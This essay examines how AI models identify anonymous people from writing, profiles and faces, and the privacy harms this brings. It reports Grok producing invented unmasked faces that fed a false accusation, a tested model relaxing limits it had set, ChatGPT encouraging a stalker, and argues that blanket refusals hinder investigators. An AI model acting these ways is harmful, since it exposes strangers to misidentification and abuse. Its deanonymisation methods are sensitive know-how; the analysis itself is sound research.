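The system is equally accurate in the top and bottom rows, and in both it finds half of the people who can be found. But the bottom row includes 9,900 people for whom any name it gives is wrong, and a 2% error rate among them produces four times as many false names as correct ones.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that, with a stricter threshold, a version of their system without the tournament could keep its precision at 90% and still find about 9% of findable people, even if only one in 10,000 of those sought was in the pool. They measured the three rates on roughly 5,000 findable and 5,000 unfindable Reddit users and put them into the formula, rather than observing this result directly.

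If one person in 10,000 is findable, 90% precision allows a false match for only about one unfindable person in a million. A test of 5,000 people cannot measure so low a rate, so the 9% must come from a threshold at which none of the unfindable users received a match. If the actual rate of false matches were one in 5,000, a test of this size would still produce no false matches more than a third of the time, and precision would be about 4%. The finding is good evidence that some people are very easy to recognise, but poor evidence that a system could search a whole platform for them without naming many strangers.

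Under the formula, matches are more reliable for people who already know a lot about their target. The man whose former partner has cut off contact may be confident that she still posts on a particular forum, so for him π is close to one and the pool is small. He would also recognise her from details that no model has. Someone who wants to unmask every anonymous critic of a politician does not know how many of them are in his pool, and could publish mostly the wrong names.

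The researcher with the war crimes video falls somewhere in between. If she has a list of the soldiers in a unit, she can look for the one whose public profile best matches an anonymous account. But one soldier will always match best, even if the account belongs to someone from another unit.

### People who had not been hiding

The main weakness of these experiments is that the subjects had made little effort to hide. The Hacker News users had published their own LinkedIn pages, and a model later removed only the most obvious clues. People who depend on a pseudonym may leave out their employer, change the name of their town or keep their hobbies to another account. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures are probably too high for such people. They argue that the rate of false matches should carry over to real use, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more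 often on an average profile. But they did not test the system on anyone who was trying to mislead.

A model may also have read the posts, and the person's own website, during training, so it could be matching them partly from memory. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory alone would not explain why their system did better when the models reasoned for longer. They did not release their code or data, for fear of misuse, so others cannot repeat their experiments exactly.

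*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It used all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, which include office workers and artists as well as scientists. On the first pass, an agent gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of these it had only found the published interviews themselves. After up to four runs each, Wen and Li kept the 43 cases (3.4% of the interviews) in which the same person came up at least three times. Some of these matches may still be wrong, because an agent can repeat a mistake and there was again no list of true names to check against.

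The researchers therefore created interviews with people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit under their own names, and collected facts about them from web pages they had linked to. An AI model then wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, including some of these facts but no names. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

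The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which people can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. The test was easier than real life because people who invite the public to question them tend to have a lot about themselves online, but the interviews gave the models much less text than a long history of forum posts would.

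Wen and Li also found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and a DeepSeek model identified 15–28% of the people without web search. When Kimi could search, its first query often included the right name. So these models relied heavily on their training data, at least for people with a public profile, and cutting off web access would not stop them from identifying people.

For everyone else, finding the right web page is the hard part. No set-up's search results included the person's name for more than 53.3% of the interviews. When the name did appear, the agent chose it 91% of the time. When it gave a different answer instead, it usually named another real person.

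Agents' confidence ratings can help separate their correct guesses from their wrong ones. The six strongest set-ups were right about only 18–45% of all the names they proposed, but about 89–97% of those they rated high or very high confidence. A careful investigator could keep only those. This filter works badly with some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 44% of the "high" answers were right, compared with 97% of the "very high" ones.

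Confident guesses correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, averaged over all the set-ups. A professor's university, subject and publications are all indexed online and together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. Militia fighters and women avoiding former partners are unlikely to have publication lists, so the headline figures probably overstate how easily a model could find them.

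Wen and Li also came closer than Lermen and colleagues to testing models on people who hide their identity. They took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, on which the models averaged 75.1%. Blanking out the names of people, places and organisations with standard software lowered the average only to 62.0%, because a job description combined with a project and a date can still identify someone. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, but at least one model still identified the right person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Several models detected facts that no longer fitted, treated them as transcript errors, and kept the correct answer.

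### Recognising someone's writing

Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people write about. Stylometry identifies writers by their style, including sentence length, punctuation, and the common words they prefer. It could identify someone who reveals no personal facts.

Early in 2026, using language models to identify anonymous writers did not look like much of a threat. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and asked it to identify the author of each of 1,000 news articles. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent listed 20 possible authors for each article, and the true author was on the list 1.2% of the time. When it had a database of journalists' earlier articles to search, that rose to 78.1%. So the agent's difficulty was in coming up with the right candidate without such a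 database.

Newer models can often identify a text's author from memory. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also identified her as the author of a pupil's progress report, a film review and, given a longer extract, a fantasy novel. A friend got the same answer for the column on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly suggested other writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that another journalist repeated the result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because Claude may have been trained on the book.

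Piper has published a great deal under her own name. When she tried the same thing with friends who had not, Claude failed to identify them. Given messages that one friend had posted in a private chat group, it named two other members, one of them Piper. She suspects that people pick up habits of style from those around them. If so, a doxxer could use a model to find the right circle of friends but still accuse the wrong person. The models often gave nonsensical reasons for their answers, much as they invent evidence for where a photograph was taken.

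*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The models had one text and a short question, with no web access, list of suspects or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers never made these reviews public, so the model cannot have memorised who wrote them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

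A Reddit user whose account reveals nothing but a username stays pseudonymous. Conference reviewers are unusually exposed because they have published papers, and the subject of a review presumably narrows the list of candidates before the model compares writing styles. Iyyer found that accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data, and that the model's own rating of its familiarity with someone predicted whether it could identify that person's work.

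This puts whistleblowers, columnists and scientists at more risk than most private people. If the man's former partner has published nothing, a model has no memory of her writing. But he may have years of her messages to give the model, and Zhang and Zhang's database suggests that such samples can make a large difference.

### Linkage in journalism

The same techniques could help investigators show that one person or office runs a network of fake accounts. The details in the posts would be a poor basis for matching these accounts, since the operators make them up. It is harder to invent a new writing style for each profile, although operators can now have a model do the writing.

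Journalists' most prominent use of AI-assisted linkage so far is an attempt to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. In *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery*, a *New York Times* investigation, Carreyrou and Freedman (2026) argued that Satoshi is Adam Back, a British cryptographer who runs a Bitcoin company. Back denied it. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, the reporters built a database of 134,308 posts written between 1992 and 2008 on three mailing lists for cryptography enthusiasts. Three separate analyses of the writing each ranked Back closest to Satoshi. He shared 67 of Satoshi's 325 distinct hyphenation errors, nearly twice as many as the next suspect.

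The newspaper also asked a linguist to compare Satoshi's writing with that of 12 suspects. The linguist had earlier helped it with the anonymous posts behind the QAnon conspiracy theory. Brave New Coin's *New York Times Names Adam Back as Bitcoin’s Creator* reports that the comparison was inconclusive. Fortune (2026) calls Back "not a bad guess", but notes that an HBO documentary had wrongly named a Canadian software developer as Satoshi two years earlier.

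The agreement between the three analyses is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all of them searched the same mailing lists. If Satoshi never posted there under his own name, π is zero, and the analyses would still rank somebody first. The people on those lists were also not much like a random sample of writers. They had been discussing electronic cash with one another for years, and Piper's friends show how alike members of a small circle can sound to a model. Back made the same objection in a post quoted by Quartz (2026), attributing the resemblance to "coincidence and similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests".

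## Putting a name to a face

A face, like a writing style, can be mistaken for someone else's. An investigator with a clear frame of a soldier, or a stalker with a snapshot of a woman on a train, may have no account or place name to start from. People often confuse three technologies that seem to offer a name. Face search compares a numerical description of a face with a database. A general vision-language model may recognise someone whose pictures were in its training data. Generative "enhancement" makes up the parts of a face that a mask or blur conceals, and cannot identify anyone.

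### Face search

A face-search system turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Lermen and colleagues used to compare written profiles. Its developers train it on many pictures of each person, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists even when the light or the angle changes. Given a new photograph, the system returns the stored faces with the closest lists, usually with a link to where each picture came from.

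How far to trust a match depends on the size of the database. If the system wrongly accepts a share *f* of strangers, and the database holds *N* people, then

expected false matches per search = *N* × *f*.

If *f* were one in 100,000, a figure chosen for illustration, a search of a roster of 2,000 soldiers would produce a false match about once in 50 searches. A search of 100 million people whose pictures a company has collected from the web would produce about 1,000 false matches. As with written profiles, the closest match is a stranger if the right person is not in the database.

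In January 2020 Detroit police arrested a man for stealing watches after a face search matched a grainy surveillance image to his old driving-licence photograph. He was innocent. A 2024 legal settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based solely on a face search.

### What a general model recognises

A vision-language model on its own has no such database. It can name a face only if its training data included enough captioned pictures of that person, which in practice means the person is famous.

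Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), asked six models to name the notable people in four images. Four models recognised Barack Obama, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name him. None named Woolf from a photograph of him, although he had used it as his public profile picture since 2018.

Some of the mistakes suggest that the models relied on context as well as faces. Mistral Small 3.2 mistook Priscilla Chan, walking beside her husband Mark Zuckerberg, for Sheryl Sandberg. Sandberg looks nothing like Chan, but she is a former colleague of Zuckerberg's and appears in many photographs with him. Llama 4 Scout, shown a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film, listed mostly actors from an older one. Gemini 2.5 Flash named all four actors correctly, though the poster came out after its training data ended. The cast announcement, which came earlier, may have helped.

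A model can also compare two photographs without knowing who is in them. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open models on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares the models' best scores on several sets of photographs with the scores of a specialist face-recognition system.

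| Photographs | Best vision-language model | Specialist system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Faces at different angles | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Pictures taken up to 30 years apart | 68.5% | 98.3% |
| Faces from four ethnic groups | 69.5% | 98.4% |

The model with the best overall average, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right on 76.7% of the pairs labelled Caucasian but only 60.4% of those labelled African. The specialist system scored 99.3% and 98.3%.

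*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found another obstacle to using such models for search. Only four of the models it tested gave similarity scores fine-grained enough to set a threshold that wrongly matches just one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. Even that threshold would be far too loose for a large database, since each search of 100 million people would return 100,000 false matches. The models did better when scores were averaged over several pictures of each person, which an investigator with a long video might have.

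Both studies tested fairly small open models, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 can match faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because the licences on the photographs ruled them out.

### Why an invented face identifies nobody

An image generator learns what faces usually look like. If a user gives it a picture of a masked man and asks it to remove the mask, it draws a nose, mouth and jaw that suit the eyes, the lighting and the faces it was trained on. The photo doesn't show the man's jaw, so the generator has nothing to copy. If the user asks again, it may draw a different jaw.

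Suppose the visible eyes and forehead would fit one man in 10,000. The United States has roughly 130 million adult men, so about 13,000 would fit. The generator draws one of the many faces that could go with these eyes, and that face may not belong to any real person. Even if it always drew one of the 13,000 men, it would draw the right one about once in 13,000 attempts.

Information theory gives a more general form of the argument, known as the data-processing inequality:

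*I*(identity; finished picture) ≤ *I*(identity; visible part).

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The finished picture depends on the man's identity only through the part of his face that the camera recorded, so it cannot reveal more about him than that part did. It looks more informative, though, and a viewer or face-search system cannot distinguish the real half of the face from the half that was filled in.

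The visible part of a masked face is still evidence. In 2020 the US standards agency, NIST, tested face-matching algorithms on pictures with masks drawn over them. The best algorithms failed to match about 5% of the masked faces to another photograph of the same person, compared with about 0.3% without masks, and many others failed 20–50% of the time. Suppose an investigator had a list of 5,000 officers that included the man in the video. If his eyes fit one man in 10,000, the list would contain about 0.5 false matches on average. She would look for him by comparing his eyes with the photographs on the list, without adding an invented jaw, which could only mislead her.

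### How developers test refusals

A developer can train a model not to name the faces it recognises, but it is hard to find out how well this works in the newest models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that pair an image with a request the model should not fulfil. OpenAI scores them by "safe completion", the share of responses that do not break its policies, and reports that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can pass by refusing or by giving a harmless answer, such as describing a man's clothes instead of naming him. The score covers image safety in general, so it does not show how often the model names a stranger when asked.

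Anthropic's guide for developers, *Vision*, states categorically that Claude refuses to name people in images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section that measures this. Its closest test covers "tracking and surveillance". Anthropic's policy experts write a user's character and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

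Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than Mythos 5 when run without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed, across several subjects, that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. The system prompt used on Anthropic's own chat site improved its behaviour in general. These findings don't measure face identification separately, since a user can track someone without a photograph.

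In 2023, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V, its first widely released model that could accept images, would identify celebrities, politicians and the company's own employees from photos. The model refused more than 98% of the time.

*MultiPriv* (2025) tested whether models from several companies would extract and connect personal details from images, using synthetic profiles so that no real person was exposed. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused often, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often. Llama-4-Maverick, which people can download, refused no more than 0.34% of requests in any category. QvQ-72B-Preview, also downloadable, refused under 2% in every category in English but up to 29% in Chinese.

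A flat refusal to name faces hinders investigators. A researcher who wants to know which general is standing beside a mass grave gets no more help than someone asking about a woman on a train, although the general is a public figure and the woman is not. The refusal also doesn't protect people whose pursuers already know them, such as the former partner of the man with the holiday photograph.

### The smart glasses

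In October 2024, 404 Media reported that two Harvard students had demonstrated a system that could name passers-by. The students sent video from Meta's camera glasses to a computer, where a program picked out faces and submitted them to a commercial face-search site. A language model read the web pages that came back and worked out the person's name. Searches of public records could add a home address, and the results appeared on the wearer's phone. In a video of the demonstration, the students greeted strangers as if they had met before.

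Face search made the identification, and the language model did the clerical work of reading many pages and picking out the name. That work would take a person several minutes. Without that delay, the wearer could learn a stranger's name while she was still standing there.

A rule against naming people in images would not have stopped the language model, because it only had to read text. Meta likewise said that its glasses had no built-in face recognition and that the students' software would have worked with a photograph from any camera.

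The students did not release their code, and they published advice on how to be removed from the databases they had used. Their video is good evidence that the parts work together, but it doesn't reliably show how often the system would correctly name a random passer-by, since people choose what to include in a demonstration video.

### Masked immigration officers

In 2025 many US immigration officers wore masks during arrests. That August, *Politico* reported that an activist in the Netherlands, working with volunteers, had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. A generative model filled in the hidden part of each face, and the volunteers ran the resulting image through face search. The activist said the method worked if at least 35% of the face was visible.

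The 35% is a condition for getting a usable picture, which may still be incorrect. The figure of 20 officers doesn't measure the method's precision, because it leaves out the wrong candidates the searches also produced.

The method may still find the right man sometimes. If the eyes and brow in the finished picture are his, a face-search system may return him despite the invented jaw. But it will also return people who happen to resemble the invented parts. Unless the volunteers find independent evidence, such as a post in which one of the candidates mentions his job, they risk publishing a lookalike's name.

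### The Minneapolis shooting

On 7 January 2026 an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. The officer wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Within hours, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him, and Grok generated an image of an unmasked face. Lead Stories (2026) found several versions circulating, including one in a post asking whether anyone had seen the man.

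A name soon circulated with the picture. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes what happened to two men with that name. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find strangers attacking him on his Facebook page. He pointed out that he had 20 inches of hair, did not live in Minnesota and did not work for ICE. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, and the newspaper said it suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign.

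Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details. He said the result may look clear but be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) confirmed that the pictures were AI alterations of the video and that the gun-shop owner was not the officer.

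Nobody has shown that the name came from the picture. NPR could not establish the name's source, and Gizmodo suggested that it may have started with the newspaper publisher, who worked in the right city. The picture probably made the accusation more believable by giving people a face to go with the name, and few of them probably compared that face with the long-haired man in Missouri.

People also made mistakes that day without any AI. Briceño (2026) reported in *This isn’t a photo of Renee Nicole Good* that users shared a photograph of another woman as a picture of the victim. The photograph came from a 2020 Facebook post by the university Good had attended, and the post named the other woman. Anyone who found that post could correct the error, but a face invented by AI has no original to find. A chatbot may not be able to identify the fake either, since Anthropic warns users not to rely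 on Claude to detect AI-generated images.

The *Star Tribune* was among the first to name the actual officer, and NPR and others also named him. They did not need his face to identify him, because federal officials had mentioned that a car had dragged the officer during an earlier operation, and court documents about such an incident in a Minneapolis suburb the previous June contained his name. This was record linkage through one unusual event, and other reporters could check it by reading the same documents.

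### Whether to identify officers

The argument for identifying officers is that they can detain people and use force on the public's behalf, and nobody can complain about, sue or prosecute an officer without knowing who he is. Masks also make it easier for criminals to pose as officers. In July 2025 the Democratic senators Alex Padilla and Cory Booker introduced a bill that would have required immigration officers to display identification and banned them from wearing most face coverings.

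The argument against naming officers is that a name quickly leads people to an officer's home and family. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, has defended masks by saying that officers face threats and assaults. In September 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged three women who, prosecutors said, had followed an ICE officer home, streamed the journey live and revealed the address, none of which required AI. In June of that year Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, had proposed a bill to make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation.

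Much of this conflict is about who gets the information. A visible badge number would let a court or a complaints body identify the officer without making his name public. But this depends on the complaints body doing its job, and people who try to unmask officers often do so because they think it won't.

The case for publishing an officer's name is much stronger if he has killed someone than if he only appears in a video of an arrest. It does not extend to either officer's address. Publishing a list of every officer volunteers can identify ignores this difference and exposes people whom nobody has accused of anything specific.

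Both sides have reason to object to invented faces, though, because an invented face can lead to the wrong name. If it does, a stranger receives the threats and the officer who fired remains unidentified.

### Face matching in war-crimes work

People who investigate war crimes use face search too, but on faces that a camera recorded. Ukraine's government began using it in March 2022, partly to identify dead Russian soldiers so that it could tell their families. If a match was wrong, the government could tell the wrong parents that their son had died.

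Later that year Bellingcat investigated a video in which a man in Russian-aligned forces mutilates a Ukrainian prisoner. The man wore a distinctive wide-brimmed hat and a bracelet. Bellingcat found a fighter with the same hat and bracelet in other footage from the war, where his face was easier to see. It traced him to a named man and then telephoned that man. The hat and bracelet connected the two sets of footage, so the identification did not rest on facial resemblance.

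The researcher with the video of the roadside shooting could use face matching in a similar way. If satellite images give her a date and other evidence shows which unit held the road, she can limit the face search to that unit's 2,000 soldiers. If one matches, she can look for evidence independent of his face, such as a scar or tattoo, a rifle with the same unusual sight, or a post that puts him in the area that week.

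These checks help only if a wrong match could fail them. A photograph of the soldier in the unit's uniform adds almost nothing, because the investigator took him from the unit's own list, and all 2,000 men on it have the same uniform. A post that puts him in a hospital 500 kilometres away on the day of the killing would rule him out, however well his face matches.

The investigator can also leave the man in her videos unnamed. To tie him to several sites, as the Centre for Information Resilience did with commanders in El Fasher, she only needs to match the faces in her videos to each other. A file that describes "the man with the bandaged hand, seen in three videos" is useful to a court, which can add his name later if a witness or a captured document supplies it.

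## Does AI add harm when the information is already public?

The man's former partner put the holiday photograph online, where anybody could study the balcony and the harbour. The armed men in the researcher's video let someone film them. A model that identifies the location of either one reveals nothing secret, so a developer might conclude that the model can safely answer both requests.

The argument that AI adds no harm is that the facts are public and anyone determined enough could find them without it, so a model that collects them leaves nobody worse off. If that is right, refusing to collect them protects no one and deprives investigators of useful help.

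American law contains a version of this argument. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies, which may withhold some of them to protect personal privacy. FOIA Wiki's *Waiver and Prior Disclosure* explains that an agency generally can no longer withhold information on these grounds once it is in a permanent public record, because withholding something "truly public" would serve no purpose.

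Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) uses the phone book as an example. American cities once delivered nearly everyone's address and number to every home, and people thought it normal. But each book covered only one area. A man looking for a former partner who had moved away would have had to guess her city first, and she could have paid to keep her number out of the book.

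### Public but hard to find

The US Supreme Court limited the "already public" argument in 1989. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal-history records ("rap sheets") of several brothers whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the dead brothers' records but not those of the one still living.

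The FBI had compiled these files from information that local police and courts sent in. The correspondent could have looked for arrests at local courthouses, as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* notes. The Court still ruled unanimously for the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the victory "strikingly broad".

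Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that gathering facts into one computerised summary threatens privacy in a way that leaving them scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country does not. The government had spent money to compile and index the files, which showed that the facts in them were not freely available. The Court called such facts "practically obscure". Practical obscurity is the protection people have when public facts about them are scattered and hard to collect.

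The decision interprets one exemption in FOIA, a law about federal agencies. It does not stop a company from visiting the same courthouses, copying the records and selling them, and it places no duty on a chatbot. It also shows that protecting obscurity can hinder journalism, since the people who lost were journalists looking into government contracts. The Court reasoned that FOIA exists to show what the government is doing, and that one private man's arrest record would reveal little about that.

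Data brokers are companies that copy and sell such records. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, compares a paper record in a filing cabinet with a broker's listing of the same fact. To get the paper record, a man has to know roughly where a woman lives, go to a government building, fill in any required forms and perhaps wait. The trip also gives him time to reconsider, and a clerk sees his face. To get the listing, he needs her name and perhaps her approximate age, and he can be anywhere in the country.

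Some listings cost less than a dollar. Komando (2026), in *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met*, puts the lowest price at $0.95 for a file with a person's address, phone number, age and relatives. (A company that removes people from these sites sponsors the column, so it has a reason to sound alarmed.)

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove describes a further problem, which he calls aggregation. Facts that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. Suppose a woman posts a picture of her dog in a park, complains that her new office is next to a noisy station, and thanks the instructor of a Tuesday evening class. Someone who combines these posts can work out where she will be at seven o'clock on Tuesday. She published each post, but nobody had published where she would be, which is the fact that puts her in danger. The premise that the facts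 are already public is therefore false in cases like this.

Aggregation can't be wrong in itself, though, because investigators do it constantly. The BBC's team did it to show where and when the Cameroon killings took place. Solove's idea explains how public facts can hurt someone, but not when it is acceptable for an investigator to combine them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum tries to supply that test with her theory of contextual integrity, set out most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes any flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Each social setting has norms for these features. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer. She considers a flow that breaks these norms a presumptive violation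 of privacy, even if the recipient could have learned the same thing elsewhere.

The woman with the balcony shared her view of the harbour with people who might enjoy it. When her former partner works out her location from it, a different person is receiving a different kind of information. Nissenbaum argues that norms come from what people in a setting reasonably expect of one another. This is a reply to the objection that anyone may look at what she posted publicly, since few people who post a view of a harbour expect a stranger to calculate their position.

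She also accepts that a flow of information can break the norms and still be justified if it serves important values better than the old practice did. Militiamen who post a video of a killing for their admirers do not expect it to reach a prosecutor, but the case for holding killers to account easily outweighs that expectation.

The theory gives the right answer in both cases, but people can disagree about what the norms are, especially when the technology is new. If everyone came to assume that any holiday picture gives away its location, the expectation that protects the woman would disappear, and a crude reading of the theory would imply that she no longer had a complaint. Nissenbaum's appeal to values is meant to rule out that conclusion, but developers still have to make a moral judgment about each kind of request.

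### Hours saved and skills gained

Being able to find public facts is different from being willing to put in the effort, and the claim that anyone determined could find them confuses the two. A trained investigator can often work out where a photograph of a harbour was taken without help, and a model saves her an afternoon. An untrained man might study the same photograph for a week and learn nothing because he doesn't know which details matter, so the model gives him a skill he lacks.

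The argument is also inconsistent. If a model adds no harm because a determined stalker would have found the woman anyway, it also adds no benefit by helping a determined investigator find the road. A developer that counts the saved afternoon as a benefit to the investigator has to accept that the model also helps the stalker by saving him time.

Uplift is the usual term for what a user can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The amount of uplift depends heavily on what the user could already do, which differs from task to task. The table gives rough estimates for someone in the United States.

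| Task | Skilled investigator without AI | Untrained person without AI | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a home address from a full name | Minutes, through a broker | Minutes, through a broker | Very little |
| Name a passer-by from a photograph | Minutes, through face search | Minutes, through face search | Faster reading of the results |
| Locate a photograph with no copy online | Hours or days, if at all | Rarely possible without a readable sign | Time for the investigator, a skill for the novice |
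| Name the person behind a pseudonym | Hours or days of reading | Rarely possible | Cheap reading, for a few dollars a person |

So the "already public" argument is strong for addresses and weak for photographs and pseudonyms, even though all four tasks start from public material.

The time a search takes matters even when it requires no special skill, because most people are only somewhat determined. Suppose that 10,000 people want to find someone who has cut off contact with them. Of these, 9,000 would spend ten minutes on it, but only 1,000 would spend a whole evening. If a model shortens the search from an evening to ten minutes, 9,000 people succeed instead of 1,000.

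The extra 8,000 are probably less dangerous, since they would have given up without AI. If one in ten of the persistent searchers goes on to hurt or threaten the person they looked up, and one in 100 of the extra searchers does, the number of victims rises from 100 to 180. If none of the extra searchers would ever do anything, the number stays at 100, and the argument that AI adds no harm holds. These figures are invented to illustrate the disagreement, which is about how dangerous people are if a little effort is enough to put them off.

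A model also saves an investigator a smaller share of her time than it saves a stalker, because she has to check the result and he may not. If a video takes six hours to locate and four to check, and a model cuts the six hours to ten minutes, her job still takes more than four hours. A stalker who skips the checking finishes in ten minutes.

But many untrained people have good reasons to want the skill. A two-person newspaper in a country at war has no open-source team, and neither does a family looking for a missing son. If a developer used expertise to tell investigators from stalkers, it would reserve the tools for the large organisations that need them least.

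The existing tests provide little evidence of how large any of these effects are. Bellingcat, Anthropic and the university teams mostly measured how well models locate photographs, rather than how much models help people locate them. A direct test of uplift would give volunteers' own photographs to professionals and novices, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine. The uplift would be the difference in performance between those with a chatbot and those without.

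### Brokers, stalkers and people at risk

Defenders of the argument can fairly point out that search engines and data brokers existed before AI language models. Sherman writes that abusers have used people-search sites for decades to track down the people they stalk, assault and sometimes murder, and that women bear most of the harm. In 1999 a New Hampshire man paid an online broker for a young woman's workplace address, then went there and killed her. In June 2025 a gunman attacked two Minnesota state legislators and their spouses at their homes. According to an FBI affidavit, notebooks belonging to the man charged with the attacks listed 11 people-search services.

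Sherman concedes that a violent person could find these sites through an ordinary search engine, and he blames the brokers for selling the addresses. His narrower complaint about chatbots is that some give out a home address directly, as journalists' tests have found, and others tell the user where to look, which makes an easy search slightly easier. If the brokers' listings disappeared, chatbots' help with searching would matter much more. A model that could piece an address together from old court filings and a relative's posts would then be doing what the broker does now.

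Determined stalkers have also long been able to find people whose information was obscure. The man in Tokyo did it by patiently studying reflections. Komando describes two arrests in August 2026. In each case, police said a man had picked out a stranger on social media. In the Illinois case, officers found the man near a woman's home at 2:39 a.m. with burglary tools, and said he had "researched" and found the address. The column doesn't mention AI in either case.

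These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include only the men who succeeded. A man who searched for an hour, found nothing and gave up does not appear in any police report, so nobody can count how many people obscurity has protected in this way.

In the Washington State case, police told reporters that most stalking follows a bad breakup. A former partner usually knows the victim's address already, so public records add nothing unless she moves. If she has moved to another town, she depends on practical obscurity more than almost anyone, and the person looking for her already knows her habits.

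She can use the same tools herself. Before posting a photograph, she can ask a model to guess where it was taken, then crop out the details that reveal the location. An agent can search for her name, list the sites that show her new address, and draft removal requests. Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, acknowledges that people may benefit from knowing a stalker's tactics, but notes that plenty of public material written for victims already exists.

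Her task is harder than his because she has to find every leak, including the ones in her friends' photographs, while he needs only one. She also benefits only if she knows she is at risk. But checking her own exposure used to take the same skills as an investigation, so a model helps her most if she has no training. A developer who blocked all searches for personal information would also stop her from using the model to check her own.

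### What prosecutors and victims have documented

If models make it easier to find people, some of the harm should appear in court cases. A few stalking cases now involve AI, but the model usually did something other than find the victim.

The best-known case is the prosecution of a Pittsburgh man. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) summarises an indictment covering 11 victims in several states. He turned up at women's homes and workplaces, threatened them, and published their names and locations. Prosecutors alleged that he tried to meet women at gyms "relying on advice" from a chatbot.

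Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT, which the man called his "therapist" and "best friend". According to the indictment, it encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. Neither account claims that ChatGPT identified any of the women or found out where they lived. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that he met most of them in person.

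He pleaded guilty in March 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) repeats that the indictment described his reliance on a chatbot. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years. The plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not how much difference the chatbot made. Since he recorded threats on his own podcast, he might have gone to the same gyms without any encouragement.

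A San Francisco woman also alleges encouragement in a lawsuit against OpenAI, described in Dupré's *Stalker's Best Friend*. She claims that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions after he began using it to talk through their breakup, and that the company failed to act when she begged it for help.

In a Florida case, it was the user who gave the chatbot personal information. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news page relaying a *USA Today* report, says that a 25-year-old told ChatGPT about his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went, and later described plans to rape and kill her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

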